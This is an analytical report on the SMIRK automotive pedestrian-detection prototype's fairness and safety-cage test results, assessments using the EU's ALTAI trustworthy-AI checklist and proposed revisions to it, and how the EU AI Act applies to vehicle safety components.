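Fairness was also a high priority in the prototype. Borg and colleagues started from a standard list of eight software qualities and added fairness and interpretability. They turned fairness into two data requirements, one on gender and one on age, to be interpreted according to the Ethics Guidelines. They cite their ALTAI study when explaining why they report test results separately for groups such as men, women and children, which is the clearest influence of the checklist on the finished system.

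The simulator's catalogue limited which figures Borg and colleagues could use. They chose eight: four men, three women and one boy. All the children in the catalogue are boys and all the road workers are men. They designed the prototype only for upright pedestrians, which leaves out the wheelchair users whom Company X had planned to consult.

Borg and colleagues based the mix of human figures on pedestrian deaths in Sweden and raised the share of women to reduce possible gender bias. The whole dataset is 50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children, but the detector was trained on only three figures, two men and a woman, so the age requirement had no effect on its training. Keeping the child for verification made the test harder, but SMIRK still detected the child in 99.4% of the relevant images within 80 metres.

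The safety cage affected the three figures in the verification data very differently:

| Figure | Misses, detector alone | Misses with safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker (the only adult man) | 54 | 2,600 |
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Each figure appears in about 69,300 images. When the system missed the child, the child was usually more than 80 metres away, beyond the range that the requirements cover. Misses rose sharply for the construction worker, who accounts for 92% of the misses that the cage added.

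These data cannot separate the effect of sex from that of clothing, because the only man is also the only person in work clothes. Clothing is the more likely explanation, because the cage is designed to reject whatever looks unfamiliar, and two of the three training figures were men but neither was a construction worker.

Borg and colleagues do not discuss this rise. They call children the most troublesome group and show that SMIRK meets the requirements for them as well. The construction worker would probably fail the same check. The cage made SMIRK miss him in 2,546 more images, all within 50 metres. The child appears in 30,731 images at that range, and the worker follows the same scripted routes, so he should appear in about as many. That would put his miss rate at about 8%, above the 7% limit. The overall average hides this, and a car may well meet road workers.

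### Simulated driving tests and lessons learned

The team also tested the whole system in simulated driving. They selected 25 scenarios from the 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position, distance, direction and speed, which together covered every pair of values. They chose another 13 with geometric shapes instead of pedestrians.

SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 58 kilometres an hour and barely slowed down. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and SMIRK cut the speed from 40 to 11 kilometres an hour before the impact. SMIRK detected both pedestrians at the first opportunity, but they were too close for the car to stop in time. Only four scenarios involved the construction worker, too few to show that the cage often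 rejects him.

SMIRK never braked for a shape, and the tests also succeeded when the team randomly varied the numerical settings by up to 10%. This is weak evidence about ghost braking on real roads, however. Borg and colleagues warn that a simulated scene contains only what someone puts there, so the tests included spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids but no deer or road signs. All the shapes had the same simple radar signature, and the team acknowledges that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. The cage is switched off within 10 metres because it could not reliably tell cylinders from people.

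Borg and colleagues point out that the measure for choosing the best of several trained networks could include fairness, but they used a single measure of detection accuracy because it was easier to understand. Fairness therefore influenced the data and the reporting of results, but not the choice of network.

Accountability was also a problem. Industry partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, and Borg and colleagues warn that legal discussions can completely stall such projects. So that the project could go ahead, they removed most of the record of which partner had contributed what and added disclaimers that SMIRK is only for simulators. Outsiders can inspect the code, data and safety case, far more than a commercial supplier would normally allow, but they can't always tell which company was responsible for which part.

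## Three proposed changes to the checklist, and what later uses show

Borg and colleagues ended their study by proposing three changes for the next edition of ALTAI: versions for different stages of a system's life, adaptations to particular industries, and better organisation. That edition does not seem to have appeared. In May 2026 *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* still cited the 2020 list, and a Norwegian study published that September used it with the original web tool. The proposals have therefore not been officially tried, but other projects have adapted ALTAI or written their own lists, and their experience is relevant to all three.

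### Versions for different stages of development

Borg and colleagues argue that a team cannot add ethics, like safety, to a finished system. Because many of ALTAI's questions are worded as though the product already exists, the researchers want separate versions for the concept, development and operation stages. At the concept stage, for example, SMIRK's developers could decide whose images to collect, but they could not yet report how often the network missed children.

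Borg and colleagues also want the list to make reassessment easier, because developers now change software continuously. SMIRK-Federated would retrain its network every night. ALTAI already has a question (7.6) about repeating the assessment, and Company X planned to repeat it much as it would renew its safety certificates. But answering all 69 questions after each nightly retraining would be impractical. A workable version would have to mark the answers that retraining can change, such as those on accuracy and bias, so that developers could skip the rest, such as whether the company has an ethics board.

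AI-PROGNOSIS, an EU-funded medical project, has since tried something similar. It is developing models that estimate a person's risk of Parkinson's disease, the likely progression of the disease and the response to medication. According to *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be* (2026), the team assigned ALTAI's seven requirements to six stages of its work: design, data preparation, model development, interface design and deployment, external validation, and overall governance. For example, the privacy and fairness requirements guided the team's checks on data, and the robustness requirement led to stress tests during model development.

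This supports the aim of the proposal more than the idea of separate versions. Most requirements came up at several stages. For example, the team considered fairness when it prepared the data and again when it tested the models on new groups of patients. Separate checklists would have to repeat such questions, or a team might think it had dealt with fairness for good. A single list that specified the evidence due at each stage would be simpler. The paper does not compare the project with one that had no such plan, so it cannot show that the plan improved the models.

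The EU project AITHENA worked on explainable AI for automated vehicles and wrote its own checklist. In *Lessons learned and policy recommendations*, Wijbenga, Linden and colleagues (2025) advise the checklist's users that the evaluation will vary between development and operation. They leave out the difficult part, which is specifying the checks that belong to each phase.

### Versions for particular industries

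The second proposal is to write versions of ALTAI for particular industries, as engineers did when they adapted the general safety standard IEC 61508 into ISO 26262 for cars, among others. Borg and colleagues suggest setting up task forces of ethicists and engineers for fields such as medicine, finance and cars. These groups could begin by adding examples to the existing questions. The need became obvious to Borg and colleagues when they assessed accountability, because the list gives little guidance to a company that supplies one part of a larger product.

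Researchers at the University of Graz were already working on an automotive list. *Applying the HLEG's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (Andrews and Veljanova, 2021) presented their VERDI catalogue in early 2021, so it was not a response to the SMIRK study. The catalogue is for manufacturers of cars at SAE Level 3, where the system drives but a human must be ready to take over. Its six core areas are transparency, privacy and data governance, autonomy, fairness, responsibility and accountability, and protection. Each area contains criteria, and each criterion has indicators.

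VERDI's protection area explicitly includes other road users. With that wording, Borg and colleagues might have kept question 5.9, about people the system affects. But VERDI is only half of what they had in mind. Its supporting studies came from ethics, law, sociology and psychology, and Andrews and Veljanova list none from engineering.

AITHENA's many engineers fitted sensors to real cars and tested driving software. The project also adapted existing ethical frameworks into a checklist on fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. For accountability, Wijbenga and colleagues recommend a matrix that records who carries out each task, who answers for it, whom to consult and whom to inform. The matrix covers developers, integrators, operators, maintainers and regulators. Borg and colleagues lacked this guidance. With such a matrix, Company X could have written "carmaker" beside the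 questions about dashboard messages instead of marking them "not applicable".

A survey within AI-PROGNOSIS suggests what might happen if engineers adapted the list on their own. Ten developers and data scientists rated how important each part of ALTAI was to their project, and the team converted the ratings to a scale that in practice runs from 3.3 to 10. Accuracy was among the highest-rated parts, while effects on work and on society scored only 4.8 and 4.7. None of the ten thought environmental well-being was relevant, although the project monitors how much computing its models need. Borg and colleagues also excluded the environmental questions. *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be* acknowledges that ten people on one medical project prove little about engineers in general. Still, the pattern is a good reason to keep ethicists on the task forces.

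Other industries want more specific guidance too. *E-LENS* (2025) cites a review that found that ALTAI lacks actionable recommendations for industry. But demand for adapted lists is weaker evidence than a test showing that they work. Such a test would require two teams to assess the same car, one with the general list and one with an automotive version, and compare the problems they found.

### Four assessments of one product recommender

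In *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (2026), Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF applied ALTAI to a system very unlike SMIRK. The system recommends products on a website where people buy and sell used goods. The company behind the website had bought the recommender ready-made and knew little about how it worked. Its senior staff could not answer several of ALTAI's questions.

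The researchers, whose expertise covered human-computer interaction, machine learning and data protection, first studied the checklist together. Each then tried the section on human agency and oversight, and they discussed what they had found unclear. After that, each completed the whole list independently. A senior manager and a senior technical employee of the company completed a fourth assessment together.

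| Assessor | Transparency | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 0 | Fairness 0, privacy moderate, the rest low to middling |
| Analyst 2 | About 3 | Mostly about 3, but technical robustness and safety about 1.5 |
| Analyst 3 | About 3 | Societal and environmental well-being 3.5 to 4, accountability about 3, fairness below 1 |
| The company | About 4 | Privacy about 4, the rest 1 to 1.5 |

The assessors came closest to agreeing on technical robustness and safety, which they tended to score low. The company gave itself the highest of the four scores on transparency, although it could not inspect the inner workings of the product it was rating.

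Part of the explanation is that the web tool had no "don't know" option, so the assessors had to guess. Analyst 1's zeros may mean that the recommender was opaque or only that the analyst lacked information, and the diagram looks the same in both cases. Tokas and colleagues also blame broad questions and differences in values, but their study cannot separate these causes. They conclude that the diagrams are useful for discussion but not objective measurements.

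The tool's recommendations were sensible but generic. One was to provide a "stop button", which means little for an online shop. The tool also did not show which answers led to each recommendation. The company praised the list's thoroughness but found the exercise of very little use for evaluating its product, because the questions seemed meant for firms that develop their own AI.

Tokas and colleagues therefore want a tool that adapts to the industry, the assessor's role and the kind of system, and that lets assessors record their confidence and assumptions. This supports and adds to the second proposal by Borg and colleagues, since a version for the car industry would still need different questions for suppliers and carmakers. A carmaker that bought SMIRK from Company X would, much like the Norwegian website, be responsible for a network it had not trained.

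The scores are also a reason to doubt the single agreed assessment published in the SMIRK study. If people who have prepared together can still differ this much, an agreed answer may leave out a good deal of disagreement. The SMIRK team probably disagreed less, because its members knew their system well. But Tokas and colleagues point out that assessors can in principle check answers about robustness against evidence, whereas fairness and social impact involve value judgements on which well-informed people still differ. By that reasoning, a second team would be more likely to overturn the SMIRK team's verdict on the societal questions than its answers on accuracy.

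Tokas and colleagues think ALTAI works best for a clearly bounded system that its assessors developed or know fully, and that is used in a setting critical enough for questions about safety and human oversight to make sense. SMIRK was developed in-house and is critical, but it is a component of a car, and its boundary caused the problems with dashboard messages and accessibility. Tokas and colleagues warn that their scores and specific concerns do not carry over to transport, so only their lessons about how to run an assessment apply there.

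### A reorganised list

The third proposal is to reorganize the questions. Borg and colleagues would split technical robustness and safety into "Accuracy and Robustness" and "Safety and Security", and merge the two audit questions into transparency. They would move the questions on risk training (7.4) and reporting vulnerabilities (7.7) to safety, and rename the rest of risk management "Ethics and Process Management". They also want to group the questions about direct contact with users, which would help suppliers see which ones they can pass to the carmaker.

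If the existing subsections stay whole, the section of 21 questions would gain two and split into sections of 10 and 13. Transparency would grow from five questions to seven, and accountability would shrink from eight to four. The total would still be 69, because the changes move questions without deleting any. To remove duplicates, someone would have to decide which of two similar questions to delete.

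The AI-PROGNOSIS ratings fit the proposed split well. Accuracy, reliability and fallback plans scored between 7.1 and 8.4, security between 6.0 and 6.8, and general safety between 5.0 and 5.8. A single score for the whole section would hide these differences. General safety and risk management fell into the same band, which is compatible with combining them.

The same survey is evidence against merging audits into transparency. The developers placed auditability in the highest band but traceability in the lowest of the three main bands, so they evidently saw them as different. Wijbenga and colleagues treat tracing data as part of accountability, which is the opposite of what Borg and colleagues suggest. A cross-reference between the two sections would reduce the repetition and make clear that an audit requires an outsider.

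The smallest change Borg and colleagues request, a unique number for every item, has the strongest case. Tokas and colleagues want each recommendation from the web tool to refer to the answers that triggered it, which is much easier if every question and sub-question has its own number.

### How the EU AI Act reaches driver assistance

The requirements of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, apply to cars only indirectly. An AI system can count as high-risk by being a safety component of a product that needs independent approval under certain EU laws. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act that July, defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. SMIRK would qualify on both grounds, because it is meant to prevent collisions and its ghost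 braking could cause one.

The amendment excludes systems used only for convenience or for assistance unrelated to safety, so an emergency brake is not exempt just because it is called driver assistance. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, from ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, accordingly distinguishes features for route planning or driver comfort from safety-critical controls.

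High-risk status normally brings many duties, but Article 2(2) removes nearly all of them for products covered by the laws in Section B of the Act's Annex I, which include motor vehicle laws. The only parts that apply directly are the classification rule, a new article on real-world testing and the closing articles, most of which amend other laws.

The Act's requirements are instead meant to reach cars through type-approval, in which a national authority approves a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it. According to the European Commission's *Article 107* page, the Act amends the type-approval regulation (2018/858) so that the Commission must take into account the requirements for high-risk systems when it adopts delegated acts (detailed rules under an existing law) on AI safety components. Those requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human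 oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The *Article 109* page has a similar rule for the general vehicle safety regulation (2019/2144). That rule belongs to an article on automated vehicles, so the type-approval rule matters more for an emergency brake in a car that a human drives.

Both rules bind the Commission, not Company X. "Take into account" leaves the Commission considerable freedom, and neither rule has a deadline. The July amendment, which moves machinery into Section B too, is stricter. It requires the Commission to write the corresponding AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

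ERTICO gives the same date for high-risk obligations on vehicle safety components, and Wijbenga and colleagues also say that driver assistance is subject to the Act's strict requirements. Article 2(2) contradicts both if they mean that the duties apply directly. From August 2028 the Act will classify an emergency brake like SMIRK as high-risk, but its maker will have new duties only if vehicle law imposes them.

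The Commission could add a lot to existing vehicle rules. For example, Wijbenga and colleagues point out that the UN regulation on software updates (R156) requires manufacturers to identify the systems that an update could affect, but not to analyse how the update might change an AI system's behaviour. For SMIRK-Federated, that possible change in behaviour is the main safety question.

Under the new Article 60a, EU countries may let developers test high-risk AI in vehicles under real conditions, following a plan agreed with the authorities, to check it against the Act's requirements. A supplier like Company X could use such tests to find out whether SMIRK meets those requirements before any vehicle law makes them binding.

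### What carmakers ask of suppliers

Borg and colleagues predicted that carmakers would demand such assessments. This has not been confirmed, and it is hard to check because contracts between carmakers and suppliers are rarely public. Article 25(4) of the AI Act obliges the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. This is close to what Borg and colleagues predicted, but Article 2(2) excludes vehicles from the obligation.

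Newer industry standards give carmakers something more specific to ask for. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with safety risks from AI components in road vehicles. Wijbenga and colleagues describe it as covering inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults. It brings together problems that a supplier in 2021 had to divide between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. But it does not go into particular methods such as deep neural networks, so Company X would still have to work out what evidence to provide for SMIRK's pedestrian detector.

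Wijbenga and colleagues also report that ASPICE, a framework for assessing how well a company develops automotive software, now covers machine learning. Carmakers already use ASPICE to judge their suppliers, so a company like Company X may be asked about AI in a familiar assessment, without anyone mentioning ALTAI. That would largely confirm the forecast for safety and software quality. A carmaker would have to add its own questions to find out whether the detector misses children more often than adults, or how an injured pedestrian could obtain redress.
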